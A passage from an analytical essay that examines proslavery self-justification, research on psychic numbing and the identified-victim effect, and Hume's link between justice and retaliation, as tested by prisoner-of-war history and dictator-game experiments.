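Defenders of slavery also argued that it was kind. Dew claimed that "a merrier being does not exist" than the American slave, and that only family ties were closer than those between master and slave. Calhoun asked senators to compare a sick old slave, among family and under a master's care, with a pauper in a European poorhouse. He also took the rapid growth of the enslaved population as proof that enslaved people were happy, though it proves only that they survived and had children, which owners had a financial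 reason to want.

Word choice also helped make slavery seem right. Cordell (2025) explains in *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language* that proslavery newspapers often called slaves "servants", a word that also covered paid household help in the North. Readers could then imagine slaves in sentimental stories about the home. A very sympathetic person could believe all this and feel fond of both slaves and slavery, as in Byrnes's case of a victim who seems to be doing well.

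George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, applied the same comparison to wage workers in *Sociology for the South* (1854). An employer could dismiss workers who were old or ill, whereas a master had to feed his slaves for life. Fitzhugh concluded that masters took better care of slaves than employers did of free workers. He appealed to pity for the poor, and the misery in industrial towns was real, but masters could also whip their slaves and sell their children.

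James Henry Hammond, a planter and senator from South Carolina, made a broader claim in the 1858 speech reprinted as *The 'Mudsill' Theory*. He said every society needs a class to do its menial work, as a house needs a mud-sill, its lowest timber. He claimed that northern workers were slaves in all but name, while southern slaves were "hired for life and well compensated". He thought slaves should be Black rather than white, because he considered Black people inferior and suited to the work. He appealed to his white listeners' racial pride and to the idea that somebody had to do the drudgery anyway. Dew had similarly appealed to whites who owned no slaves by telling them that all white men in the South were equal.

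Samuel Cartwright, a physician in Louisiana, offered a medical defence of slavery in 1851. He claimed that slaves who ran away had a disease, which he named drapetomania. He advised masters to house and feed slaves well, but to whip those who became sulky without cause. Running away was some of the clearest evidence that slaves were unhappy, but masters who accepted the diagnosis could think of it as a symptom and of whipping as treatment.

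These arguments were not very consistent. Dew described slaves as cheerful and devoted to their masters, but also as people who might become midnight murderers if anyone gave them hope of freedom. He blamed outsiders for giving them the idea of liberty. The delegates did not rely on the slaves' devotion. In the weeks after Brown called slaves happy, they authorized regular night patrols in the eastern counties and banned Black preachers.

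### Did belief follow interest?

If self-interest shaped people's beliefs about slavery, they should have supported it more where it was more profitable. *Deeper Roots* (Bateman and Schickler, 2023) found roughly this pattern. Well before the Civil War, the extent of slavery in an area strongly predicted how people there voted on slavery and on the rights of free Black people. But this could be because people who approved of slavery moved to places where it was common.

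Masera and Rosenberg (2020), in *Tell Me What You Grow, and I'll Tell You What You Think*, tried to get around this problem by estimating how well each southern county's land suited cotton compared with wheat, the main alternative crop that did not depend on slaves. The land stayed the same, but between 1810 and 1860 settlers opened better cotton land further west, so many older counties lost their advantage. In the typical county, the enslaved share of the population fell by 11 to 15 percentage points as a result, and political support for slavery fell by 10 to 15 points.

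The economists calculate that the loss of votes from slaveholders who moved away explains at most about 30 per cent of the political change. The rest must have come from people who stayed and voted differently, or from people who had not voted before, since turnout seems to have risen. As slavery became less profitable locally, proslavery newspapers published less about it and other newspapers published more.

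This is good evidence that money influenced politics, but weaker evidence about what anyone privately believed. The economists mention motivated reasoning as only one possible explanation. Rosenberg favours another in *Identity Politics*, a later summary of the research. Planters paid white labourers relatively well, expected loyalty in return, and influenced the local newspapers. When the planters left, their poorer neighbours had less reason to support slavery, whatever they thought of it.

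Patronage may also help explain why so many people without slaves defended slavery. About three quarters of southern white men owned no slaves. Alexander Knox, one of the few eastern delegates in the Virginia debate who apparently owned none, argued that republican government could not survive without slavery. Such men could have had a stake in slavery through their wages or their status as whites, or planters may have persuaded them. But not all of them agreed, and Bunk's *It's Time for Historians of Slavery to Listen to Economists* disputes the idea that southern whites were united behind slavery.

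Racist belief also persisted after abolition ended the investment in enslaved people that it had helped to protect. *The Unintended Consequences of Emancipation*, a study of 1,403 southern counties, finds that racist stories in newspapers became more common after slavery ended. It attributes most of the increase to competition for jobs between white and freed Black workers. That motive would still be self-interest, though different from a slaveholder's.

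### Self-serving judgment in the laboratory

Psychologists and economists can better isolate the effect of self-interest in experiments, though the stakes are much smaller. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang had students choose whether to take $6 and leave an anonymous stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. Fourteen of 19 chose the equal split.

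Another group knew their own payments but not the stranger's. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, taking $6 was also best for the stranger. Students could find out for free by clicking a button, but 14 of 32 didn't. Of the 16 students for whom taking $6 would leave the stranger only $1, six chose the equal split. Many students seem to act fairly when they can't avoid knowing the consequences, but would prefer not to know.

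The groups were small, but later experiments support the result. *Ignorance by Choice* (Linh Vu and colleagues, 2023) combined 22 such studies, with more than 6,500 participants in total. About 40 per cent of participants avoided the information when they could, and having this option made altruistic choices less common. Some participants were probably inattentive. But those who chose to find out acted more generously than people who received the information automatically, as one would expect if less generous people tend to avoid it.

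Southern politicians shut out unwelcome information on a much larger scale. From 1835 postmasters refused to deliver abolitionist literature, and from 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives had a rule against introducing antislavery petitions. Calhoun warned the Senate that debating even an unquestionable right might make it seem doubtful. Besides protecting consciences, withholding the mail was presumably also meant to prevent rebellion.

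People can also protect their conscience by thinking badly of the person they are about to harm. In *Conveniently Upset* (2015), Rafael Di Tella and colleagues paired people in a game. One player divided tokens between the two, and the other could secretly accept a side payment that made the tokens worth less. The researchers let some dividers take many of their partner's tokens and others only a few. Those who could take more did, and they were also more likely to believe that their partner had accepted the side payment. Their partners had given them no extra reason for suspicion, so these dividers probably thought worse of their partners to justify taking the tokens.

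### Whether slaveholders meant it

The historians Eugene Genovese and Elizabeth Fox-Genovese thought that slaveholders largely believed their own doctrine. In *Roll, Jordan, Roll* (1974), Genovese argued that the relationship between master and slave was paternalistic, with the master owing protection in return for labour and obedience. *I ain't tellin' white folks nuthin* (2018) describes a more recent view, that paternalism was mainly a way to defend slavery against outside criticism. Rockman notes in *Slavery and Capitalism* that historians still argue about how to describe slaveholders who claimed to dislike markets while producing the country's most valuable export.

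Genovese and Fox-Genovese called their later book on the subject *Fatal Self-Deception* (2011), and self-deception would explain how slaveholders could be both sincere and self-interested. Motivated reasoning can ease a person's conscience only if it produces real belief, because an excuse gives no comfort to someone who knows it is one. It can produce that belief by making people less critical of welcome evidence. A planter might immediately accept a report that freed people in another state were idle, but on hearing of a prosperous free Black farmer, he might ask whether the man was exceptional. Both responses would feel to him like ordinary thinking. A diary can therefore show that a slaveholder was sincere without showing that he would have believed the same things if he had not owned slaves.

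Slaveholders also saw misleading evidence. In the 1930s, some seventy years after emancipation, many former slaves were still guarded when white interviewers asked them about slavery. One of them, Martin Jackson, said that many old slaves "closes the door before they tell the truth". Slaves had a much stronger reason to look cheerful in front of an owner who could whip or sell them. An owner could honestly misread their smiles, although he also knew what he might do to them if they complained.

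Some slaveholders acted against their interests. Robert Carter III, a Virginia planter, began freeing more than 400 people in 1791. George Washington freed the people he owned through his will, so the cost fell mostly on his heirs. During the Virginia debate of 1832, a delegate reminded his colleagues that the nation's founders had owned slaves. Nobody mentioned that Washington had freed his, according to History News Network's *Another Thomas Jefferson Tried to Eliminate Slavery in Virginia*.

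Calhoun may well have believed that slavery was good, but he came close to admitting that he would have defended it even if it wasn't. Shortly before he called it a positive good, he told the Senate that slavery, "good or bad", was so much a part of southern life that destroying it would destroy southerners as a people.

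## Why sympathy does not grow with the number of victims

Slaveholders needed excuses for harming people they saw every day. But most people who bought slave-grown sugar and cotton never saw an enslaved person, and could know the scale of the suffering only as a number. Large numbers seem to move people very little. This failure of concern to grow in proportion to the number of victims is called psychic numbing. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used the term in the 1960s for the loss of feeling among survivors of Hiroshima, and the psychologist Paul Slovic later applied it to people who hear about mass death from a distance.

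### Three ways to value lives

Suppose someone would give $10 to save one stranger. With invented numbers, these are three ways the amount could change as more people need saving:

| People in danger | Rises in proportion | Flattens | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| 4 | $40 | $20 | $8 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $100 | $5 |

With 100 people in danger, each life is worth $10 in the first column of amounts, $1 in the second and five cents in the third.

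A donor whose gifts level off as the number of victims grows may still value lives consistently, because someone with $50 to spare can't give $1,000 however much he cares. But a limited budget can't explain the last column, because a person who can afford to give $10 to help one stranger can afford to give the same $10 to help a hundred.

### Birds and refugees

In the early 1990s William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so increasing the number of birds a hundredfold raised the average by a tenth. Daniel Kahneman suggested that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and base their answer on that image. But nobody had to pay, so many people may have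 named an amount that seemed decent for a good cause.

David Fetherstonhaugh and his colleagues found in 1997 that people also judge lives saved as a share of those at risk. According to *Numbing or sensitization?* by Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, the main result was that people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000. In another of the 1997 experiments, people decided how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 if 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 if 290,000 were. That is about $1,100 a life in the first case and $100 in the second.

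A likely reason is that most people cannot tell whether 4,500 is a lot of lives to save, but can easily see that 41 per cent is better than 2 per cent. Saving a single victim rates highly by this standard because it solves the whole problem.

### One named child

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 to fill in a survey, then handed them a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave statistics, including that more than 11 million Ethiopians needed food immediately. In the first experiment, with 121 people, donations averaged $2.83 for Rokia and $1.17 for the statistical victims. Psychologists call this the identified-victim effect.

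Half the people in that experiment had first read a short explanation of the effect. They gave $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 for the statistical victims, so the explanation made donations more consistent by reducing what people gave to Rokia. In a later experiment with 159 people, donations averaged $2.38 for Rokia alone and $1.14 for the statistics alone. People whose letter contained both gave $1.43, even though they had learned that the need was far greater.

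These experiments don't isolate the effect of numbers. Rokia had a name, a face and a story, and a donor could expect a few dollars to make more difference to her than to a famine. People in the first experiment didn't report significantly stronger feelings about Rokia than about the statistics. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, isolated the effect of identification better. They asked for donations to build a house for a needy family, and told some people that the charity had already chosen the family and others that it would choose one later. Neither group learned anything about the family, but people gave more if the charity had already chosen it.

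Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of numbers alone in *Compassion Fade* (2014). They asked 208 Swedish students how much they would give to Rokia, to a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, or to both. The average was 37.7 Swedish crowns for one child and 26.3 for the pair. Another 168 students could give real money from the 70 crowns they had just earned, and the averages were closer, at 24.5 crowns for one child and 21.5 for the pair. That difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that people give more to two children than to one.

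The researchers then asked 107 students to donate to one, two or eight children at a time. The average donation was 24.9 crowns for one child, 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight, so the amount per child fell from 24.9 crowns to 2.7.

### How the findings have held up

Lee and Feeley combined 41 results in *The identifiable victim effect* (2016) and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect was reliable mainly under certain conditions, such as when the victim was a poor child who was shown in a photograph and bore little responsibility for being in need.

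Even 0.05 may be too high, because journals have tended to favour experiments that find an effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman corrected the same results for this bias and estimated a correlation of 0.002. They also repeated the Rokia experiments on a large scale and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a register of replications, lists the attempt as failed and reports that the effect plausibly explains at most 0.3 per cent of the variation in giving.

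Maier and his colleagues asked about hypothetical donations, whereas Small and colleagues collected real money, so the replication was not exact. But hypothetical donations don't obviously make such effects harder to detect, since in the Swedish experiments the gap between one child and two was larger when no money changed hands.

Later results are mixed. In *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, Sabato and Kogut (2021) found that people put in a bad mood gave more to identified victims than to unidentified ones, but people put in a good mood did not. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a child generally strengthened people's emotions but did not make them willing to give more.

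The evidence about the number of victims is also mixed. *Helping one or helping many?* combines 95 samples totaling 13,259 people and reports that larger groups of victims tend to get less help. But two experiments in *The elusive power of the individual victim* showed no difference between appeals about one victim and about many.

In one of the best-known experiments on numbers, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to donate towards a drug that would save either one sick child or eight. The drug cost the same in both cases, so a donation could do eight times as much good for the group. In 2005 they reported that people offered most to a single child with a name and a photograph. When other researchers repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans, they did not find that preference, and people offered about the same for one child as for eight.

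The flattening column in the table is probably closer to how people behave than the falling one. The failed replications make it doubtful that one named child usually attracts more help than many, but they don't suggest that concern rises in proportion to the number of children. People who offer the same amount to save eight children as to save one are giving no weight to the other seven.

### Can't feel or won't feel

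Slovic and his colleagues offer one of psychology's two main explanations for why feelings might fade as victims multiply. They think people have a limited capacity for feeling, and can picture one child vividly but spread their attention too thinly over a crowd. *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which people felt less for a child whose photograph appeared alongside those of other children.

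Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne proposed in 2011 that people could feel more for a crowd than for one person but stop themselves. In their account, people expect that sympathizing with eight suffering children would be upsetting and expensive, so they suppress their feelings before those feelings grow. This resembles Byrnes's idea that people stop sympathizing because sympathy hurts.

Cameron and Payne tested the proposal by showing people either one or eight child refugees from Darfur and telling some participants to expect a request for a donation. Those who expected the request felt less compassion for eight children than for one, but the others showed no such drop. If people couldn't feel for eight children at once, expecting a request should have made no difference. In further experiments, the drop appeared only in people who were good at controlling their emotions or whom the researchers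 had told to suppress them.

Västfjäll and colleagues disagree with the avoidance account because they found that negative feelings didn't predict how much people gave. People who felt more positive gave more, and positive feelings were strongest for a single child. The researchers measured these feelings partly by the activity of the muscle that pulls the cheek back in a smile. I find this evidence less damaging to the avoidance account than they do, because they had asked people how they felt about donating, and a smile may also reflect the expected pleasure of helping. They may not have measured the distress that Cameron and Payne thought people were avoiding.

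Another of the Swedish experiments is harder for the avoidance account to explain. Västfjäll and colleagues asked 131 students what they would give to different groups of children:

| Children | Average offer (crowns) |
|---|---|
| One child | 31.8 |
| Two unrelated children | 25.9 |
| Eight unrelated children | 20.0 |
| Two children in one family | 32.9 |
| Eight children in one family | 32.1 |

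The students felt worse about the eight siblings, whom they saw in a single photograph, than about the eight strangers, and offered them more. Eight siblings need as much food as eight strangers, so anyone avoiding sympathy because helping would cost too much should have avoided it in both cases. The result suggests that people can feel for a group if they can picture it as one thing. But the offers were hypothetical, and each group had only about 26 students.

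The capacity for feeling also seems to vary between people and situations. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reports that, as the number of environmental victims grew, concern faded only among people who weren't environmentalists. Perhaps attention limits how much people feel at first, and the prospect of paying gives them a reason not to try to feel more.

The two accounts suggest different remedies. If attention is the problem, better pictures and stories should help. But if people are protecting themselves from a feeling that would require a sacrifice, numbing should be worst among those who would have to give something up, such as shoppers who buy meat from the billions of animals people farm. A vivid photograph might then only make them look away sooner. The limits on attention and the wish to avoid a sacrifice can also occur separately outside the laboratory.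 A rescuer who takes in one fugitive, for example, has no crowd to picture but may have an enormous amount to lose.

### What counting can do

An official can give 200,000 deaths a hundred times the weight of 2,000 without feeling a hundred times worse. Suppose a health ministry can spend $10 million on clean water, which would save 5,000 people, or on a new hospital ward, which would save 200. If the ministry follows a rule to save as many lives as it can with the money, it will choose clean water, even if a patient waiting for the ward has appeared on the evening news.

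Regulators use a similar rule when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. They set a dollar value for preventing one death and multiply it by the number of deaths they expect to prevent. The value per life stays the same at any number of deaths, as in the proportional column of the table. Budgets also help, because a government can commit money before a disaster, and so before anyone feels anything about the victims.

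Individuals can adopt some of this discipline. Fundraisers who use "unit asking" first ask donors what they would give to help one child, then what they would give to help the whole group. In most of the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, this made people willing to give more.

Without such a rule, people making decisions for an institution can choose plans that are expected to kill more people. Västfjäll and colleagues asked 559 students in Oregon to imagine serving on a civil defence committee after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed. The first plan had an even chance of losing 60 lives or 40, an average of 50. The second had an even chance of losing 150 lives or none, an average of 75. About half the students chose the second plan, which would kill 25 more people on average, and many said they liked the possibility that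 nobody would die.

The researchers then changed the best outcome of the riskier plan from no deaths to one, that of a named engineer whose photograph the students saw. The share choosing the plan fell to 34 per cent, although its average number of deaths rose only from 75 to 75.5 and was higher than the other plan's in both versions. Västfjäll and colleagues attribute the fall to the engineer's name and face. But adding him also removed the chance that nobody would die, and no group of students saw a version with one unnamed death, so either change could explain the result.

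Someone still has to decide that the victims being counted matter. Rules can divide a budget sensibly among them, but voters and politicians decide how large the budget is, and they can become numb to large numbers of victims like everyone else. In September 2015, a photograph of a drowned Syrian boy on a Turkish beach increased Red Cross donations more than reports of hundreds of thousands of Syrian deaths had.

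Institutions also fail to count victims, as when governments record farmed fish only by weight. Even careful counting can have reasons unrelated to the victims' welfare. Slave traders recorded how many captives they loaded and how many they landed because each death on the way cost them money.

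## Captives and prisoners of war, and restraint that depends on retaliation

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined creatures who lived among people and could reason, but were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never retaliate, however badly people provoked them. Hume thought "the laws of humanity" would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would owe them no justice. He also thought the creatures could own things only as long as people let them.

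Hume reached this conclusion because he thought justice existed only because it was useful. Rules about property and promises help people who could harm one another live in peace. He argued that nobody would have invented such rules if everything were abundant or everyone were perfectly generous, and that people rightly drop them in a famine or a shipwreck. Someone who can take what he wants from the weak at no risk gains nothing by following these rules.

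Hume wrote that people were plainly in this position with regard to animals. He thought Europeans' great superiority over "barbarous Indians" had tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position, and that they had thrown off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". He said that men in many nations had reduced women to a similar slavery, but that women could usually break up the men's alliance by charm and persuasion.

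The example of the Indians is awkward for Hume. He relied on humanity to protect those whom justice does not cover, but by his own account Europeans abandoned humanity too when they believed they had nothing to fear.

### Replies to Hume

Many critics object that Hume's theory of justice abandons those who need it most. *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015) summarizes part of this debate. Martha Nussbaum argues that Hume's criteria exclude people with disabilities, women and animals. Simon Hope replies that Hume was writing about a separate species, and so did not think any group of humans could be so much weaker than the rest. Brian Barry points out that if humans met a species with much better technology, humans would be the weak creatures, and on Hume's view justice would lapse immediately.

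Hume's defenders usually say that he left the weak out of justice but not out of morality, since people should still treat them humanely. Zagorac doubts that this protects them much. People can feel for almost anyone, but they act mostly on behalf of those close to them. Hume admired people who did more, but seldom thought they had to. The stronger party also decides what counts as kindness. In an example Zagorac takes from Michael Ridge, technologically advanced travellers find a people whose planet is heading for ecological disaster. The people refuse to leave, so the travellers take them away by force, convinced that they are doing good.

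Zagorac also argues, drawing on Annette Baier, that a group need not stay outside justice forever. If its members find a way to make their resentment felt, they can press for better rules. This is encouraging for a group that is weak because it is disorganized, but it does little for one that cannot resist.

Prisoners of war are a good test of Hume's prediction that those who can't retaliate will have only the kindness of the strong to rely on. A disarmed soldier in a camp can do hardly more to his captors than Hume's creatures could, but his government may be holding some of their soldiers and could retaliate against them.

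### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Suppose a captor gains *g* once by abusing prisoners, perhaps by seizing their food. The enemy retaliates, which costs the captor ℓ in every later period. Let δ be the weight the captor gives to the next period compared with this one, somewhere between 0 and 1. It is lower if the captor is impatient or expects the war to end soon. A loss of ℓ next month then counts as δℓ today, the same loss a month later counts as δ²ℓ, and so on. The losses add up to δℓ/(1−δ), so restraint pays when

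*g* ≤ δℓ/(1−δ)

If *g* is 5 and δ is 0.8, the right-hand side is four times ℓ. A captor that loses 2 a month to retaliation loses 8 in total, so it does better to leave the prisoners alone. If it loses only 1 a month, the total is 4 and it does better to abuse them. If the enemy can't retaliate at all, ℓ is zero and the captor gains from abuse however patient it is.

Restraint can also break down as a war ends. If ℓ is still 2 but δ falls to 0.6, the later losses add up to only 3, which is less than the captor gains.

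Sympathy makes abuse less attractive. If the captor's discomfort at cruelty reduces his gain from 5 to 3, even the weaker retaliation is enough to stop him. Without retaliation, his discomfort would have to outweigh the full gain of 5 to stop him.

In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, the political scientist James Morrow (2009) argues that states at war have to enforce the laws of war themselves, because they have no higher authority to appeal to. For this to work, each side must find it worthwhile to keep the rules if the other does. Both must also understand the rules in the same way, or one side may punish the other for something the other thought was allowed.

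Captors do not always calculate like this. Morrow describes how, on 15 August 1945, Japanese officers who had heard their emperor announce the surrender took seventeen captured American airmen out of Fukuoka and beheaded them. One of the officers, Colonel Yoshinao Sato, later testified that Japan's law on enemy airmen was meant to prevent air raids by frightening American mothers. But when the airmen were killed, there were no more raids to prevent, and the officers were about to come under American power. A military commission convicted Sato and 24 others in 1948. Revenge explains the killings better than any gain the officers could have expected.

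### Soviet and Western prisoners in German hands

The treatment of prisoners by Nazi Germany depended enormously on where they came from. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi Persecution of Soviet Prisoners of War* gives these figures for the Second World War:

| Prisoners | Captured | Died | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 5.7 million | 3.3 million | about 57% |
| British and American | 231,000 | 8,300 | 3.6% |

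German officials partly excused the Soviet deaths by saying that the Soviet Union had not signed the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war. Hume had argued similarly that a civilized nation fighting "barbarians" who follow no rules of war must stop following them too. But the museum describes the deaths as the result of deliberate policy. The Nazis regarded Slavs as subhuman and the British and Americans as racial equals, and they saw Soviet soldiers as part of a communist threat.

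The figures fit the retaliation theory, since British and American forces would eventually hold large numbers of Germans, but they fit the racial explanation equally well. German forces surrounded millions of Soviet soldiers in the first months after the invasion of June 1941, so German leaders presumably worried little about how the Soviet Union might treat German captives. Ideology and the lack of any immediate threat of retaliation both favoured abuse, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

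Racial difference alone does not lead to abuse, though. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Russia and Japan were both autocracies and their soldiers were of different races, yet both treated their prisoners fairly humanely. Japan's treatment of captives became notorious only later.

### The shackling dispute of 1942–43

A smaller dispute shows retaliation between Germany and Britain when each held the other's men. In August 1942 Canadian troops raided the French port of Dieppe with orders to bind German prisoners to keep them from destroying evidence. The Germans captured nearly two thousand Canadians and found the orders. On 8 October, after accusing the British of binding prisoners again, they began tying up men captured at Dieppe. Time's *Men in Manacles* reported that the Germans had shackled 1,376 British and Canadian prisoners and were threatening to shackle three times as many if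 Britain retaliated.

Britain retaliated. According to *Nazi Prisoners Shackled*, a newspaper report from that week, British authorities handcuffed 107 German officers and 1,269 men, a total of 1,376.

Britain and Germany disagreed about what humane treatment meant. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that the Geneva Convention required captors to treat prisoners humanely but had no rule about tying them up during fighting (Hansard, 1943). Britain forbade general orders to bind prisoners but allowed soldiers to do it when necessary, for example to prevent an escape. Germany wanted a promise that British soldiers would never do it. Eden also pointed out that the Convention banned reprisals against prisoners, although Britain had carried one out.

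Canada held many of the German prisoners and had many of its own men in German camps. *Men in Manacles* (Vance, 1995) describes how the Canadian government eventually persuaded Britain to stop shackling prisoners. The Swiss proposed that both sides remove the shackles on 15 December 1942, and Britain and Canada did so three days early. Germany kept its prisoners in shackles for almost another year.

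Guards were often more lenient than their orders required. Legion Magazine's *The ties that bind* recounts that Canadian guards dropped keys so that prisoners could free themselves between roll calls, while some German guards left the chains in a box for prisoners to put on themselves. Canadian prisoners also made keys from sardine tins. New Zealand's official history, *Prisoners of War*, reports that shackling had become largely symbolic by the second half of 1943, and that Allied governments kept this quiet for fear that German leaders would enforce shackling again. By August, only Hitler still seemed to need persuading to end it. The Red Cross obtained an assurance that the practice would end on 22 November, and the Germans saved face by stopping without an announcement.

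Retaliation therefore did not end the shackling quickly, and at first it doubled the number of men in shackles. Germany also kept shackling prisoners after Britain had stopped, as one would expect if the British reprisal had been Germany's main reason to stop. But neither government began killing prisoners over the dispute. Fear of retaliation may have prevented that, although a single case can't prove it.

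Negotiations to exchange sick and wounded prisoners fit the theory better, because Germany became more willing to release these men when it had more to gain, although their needs had not changed. After an exchange collapsed in 1940, Germany insisted on swapping equal numbers, and over fifty men whom medical commissions had approved for release died in captivity before the end of 1942. By spring 1943, Allied victories in North Africa had given Britain and the United States enough German prisoners to interest the German foreign minister. Germany proposed new terms, and that autumn the two sides exchanged more than 5,000 British and American prisoners for more than 5,000 Germans.

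### Evidence from many wars

Morrow tested these ideas on the wars between states from 1899 to 1991. According to *Gaming the Laws of War* in The New Rambler, he divided each war into pairs of opponents, such as the United States and Japan, and rated how well each country obeyed the law on nine matters, including prisoners and the protection of civilians.

In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, an article based on this research, Morrow reports that each side's conduct depended more closely on the other's if both had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified were more likely to comply, but ratification made no difference to the behaviour of other states. Compliance was also worse where individual soldiers had more scope to break the rules. A government can usually decide whether its army uses poison gas, but one frightened soldier can shoot a man who is trying to surrender.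 The other side may then mistake his crime for a policy and retaliate.

This is reasonable evidence for reciprocity, though two enemies may also behave alike because they are fighting the same war. If hunger and exhaustion make both sides crueller, both will behave worse even if neither is responding to the other.

In *Welcome Guests, or Inescapable Victims?*, Geoffrey Wallace studied the treatment of prisoners in wars between states from 1898 to 2003. He found that democracies generally abused prisoners less, and that abuse was worse in long wars of attrition and wars of conquest. He thought that retaliation, treaties and contempt for the enemy's culture mattered somewhat, but did not reliably explain how badly states treated prisoners. About a quarter of democracies still treated prisoners quite brutally, and just under a quarter of autocracies treated them fairly well.

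Wallace's results are more compatible with Morrow's than they look. Morrow looked at whether enemies' conduct was correlated, while Wallace's main measure of the threat of retaliation was whether both sides held prisoners. A government that holds prisoners may not use them to retaliate, and its enemy may not care if it does. Wallace suggests that democracies are more cautious partly because voters can punish leaders whose decisions lead to captured soldiers being harmed. An autocrat who doesn't worry about his own captured men has a low ℓ, however many of them the enemy holds.

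Conquest increases the gain from abusing captives and can remove the threat of retaliation. In an interview with Rutgers, Wallace said that former soldiers are especially dangerous to a conqueror because they are young, trained and able to organize resistance. This was one reason the Soviet Union executed more than 20,000 Poles, many of them officers, in the Katyn massacre of 1940. A conqueror who expects to destroy the enemy state also has little reason to fear its retaliation. The victims' survival becomes a problem for the stronger side, as the survival of Indians was for settlers who wanted their land.

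The war between Russia and Ukraine shows that prisoners can be abused even when each side holds the other's soldiers. In October 2024 the UN human rights office described Russia's torture of Ukrainian prisoners as widespread and systematic. About half of the Russian prisoners it had interviewed gave credible accounts of torture or ill-treatment by Ukrainians, mostly before they reached official camps. The two countries have exchanged thousands of prisoners during the war, so each has had a reason to keep captives alive. But Russia is an autocracy fighting a long war of attrition for territory it claims to have annexed, and Wallace found more abuse under each of those conditions.

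### Generosity without retaliation

Historians can rarely be certain that a captor felt safe from retaliation, but experimenters can remove the threat by changing one rule of a game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The dictator game is the same except that the second player can't refuse.

Robert Forsythe and colleagues compared the ultimatum and dictator games in *Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments* (1994). When real money was at stake, proposers in the ultimatum game tended to offer about half. Dictators gave much less, and many gave nothing. Fear of refusal therefore seems to explain much of the generosity in the ultimatum game, but not all of it.

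In *Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (2011), Christoph Engel combined results from more than a hundred papers. On average, dictators gave away about 28 per cent of the money, and about 36 per cent of them kept everything. Most dictators therefore shared something with a person who could do nothing to them. Dictators also gave more to people who seemed deserving.

This looks like good news for Hume's weak creatures, but John List (2007) showed how much it depends on what dictators are allowed to do. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, he gave each player $5 and the dictator another $5. Some dictators could only give from the extra money, while others could also take from the other player:

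| What the dictator could do | Gave something | Average amount given |
|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $1 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 10% | −$2.48 |

When dictators could take everything, they took about half of the other player's money on average. Someone who gave a dollar purely because he cared about the other player had little reason to stop once he could take a dollar instead. Many of List's dictators seem to have been trying to look decent, at least to themselves, and to have judged decency by the choices available. They gave a little when the meanest option was to give nothing, but giving nothing seemed decent enough once they could take the other player's money.

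In another version, List had both players earn their money by working, and about two-thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took. They could have taken the other player's wages without penalty, so they had evidently absorbed a rule about property and kept to it. This counts against a strict reading of Hume, since a rule that may have begun among equals still protected someone who couldn't enforce it. But the dictators were deciding about people much like themselves, whom the rule ordinarily covers. Slaveholders also respected property, but their rule didn't protect enslaved people, whom they counted as property.

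Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994) ran a dictator game in which not even the experimenter could tell who had given what, and most dictators gave nothing. This suggests that some ordinary generosity toward the powerless depends on the wish for approval.

All these games use small sums, and the players usually can't see each other. In a dictator game, a player who keeps $10 from a fellow student doesn't have to watch him go hungry. The games are therefore poor evidence about how much cruelty people would tolerate in a prison camp, but better evidence that the same people behave differently when retaliation, observers or the available choices change.

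### Does power reduce empathy?

In the cases so far, powerful people behaved worse because they risked less by abusing others. Some psychologists have proposed that power also changes how people respond to others. In *Power, Distress, and Compassion* (2008), Gerben van Kleef and colleagues had pairs of strangers tell each other about painful experiences. Listeners who generally felt more powerful reported less distress and compassion. The researchers hadn't given anyone power, however, so less compassionate people may be more likely to feel powerful.

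Experiments can avoid this problem by making some people feel powerful and not others. Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some people to recall a time when they had power over someone, and others to recall a time when someone had power over them. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006) reported that those who recalled having power were worse at taking other people's points of view. *Many Labs 3* (2016), a replication project with more than 3,000 participants at 20 universities and online, repeated one of the experiments and did not find the effect.

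Jeremy Hogeveen and colleagues used the same kind of memory task in *Power Changes How the Brain Responds to Others* (2014) and reported that people who had written about being powerful showed less activity in the brain's movement system while watching someone squeeze a ball. The study was small, and mentally imitating someone's hand movement is very different from caring whether that person is in pain.

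These results give little reason to think that a brief feeling of power makes people less empathetic. They are much weaker evidence about actual power over others, because remembering a time when one was in charge is very different from running a plantation for twenty years. A planter can hire an overseer to do the whipping out of his sight, which could reduce his sympathy even if power had no direct effect on his mind.

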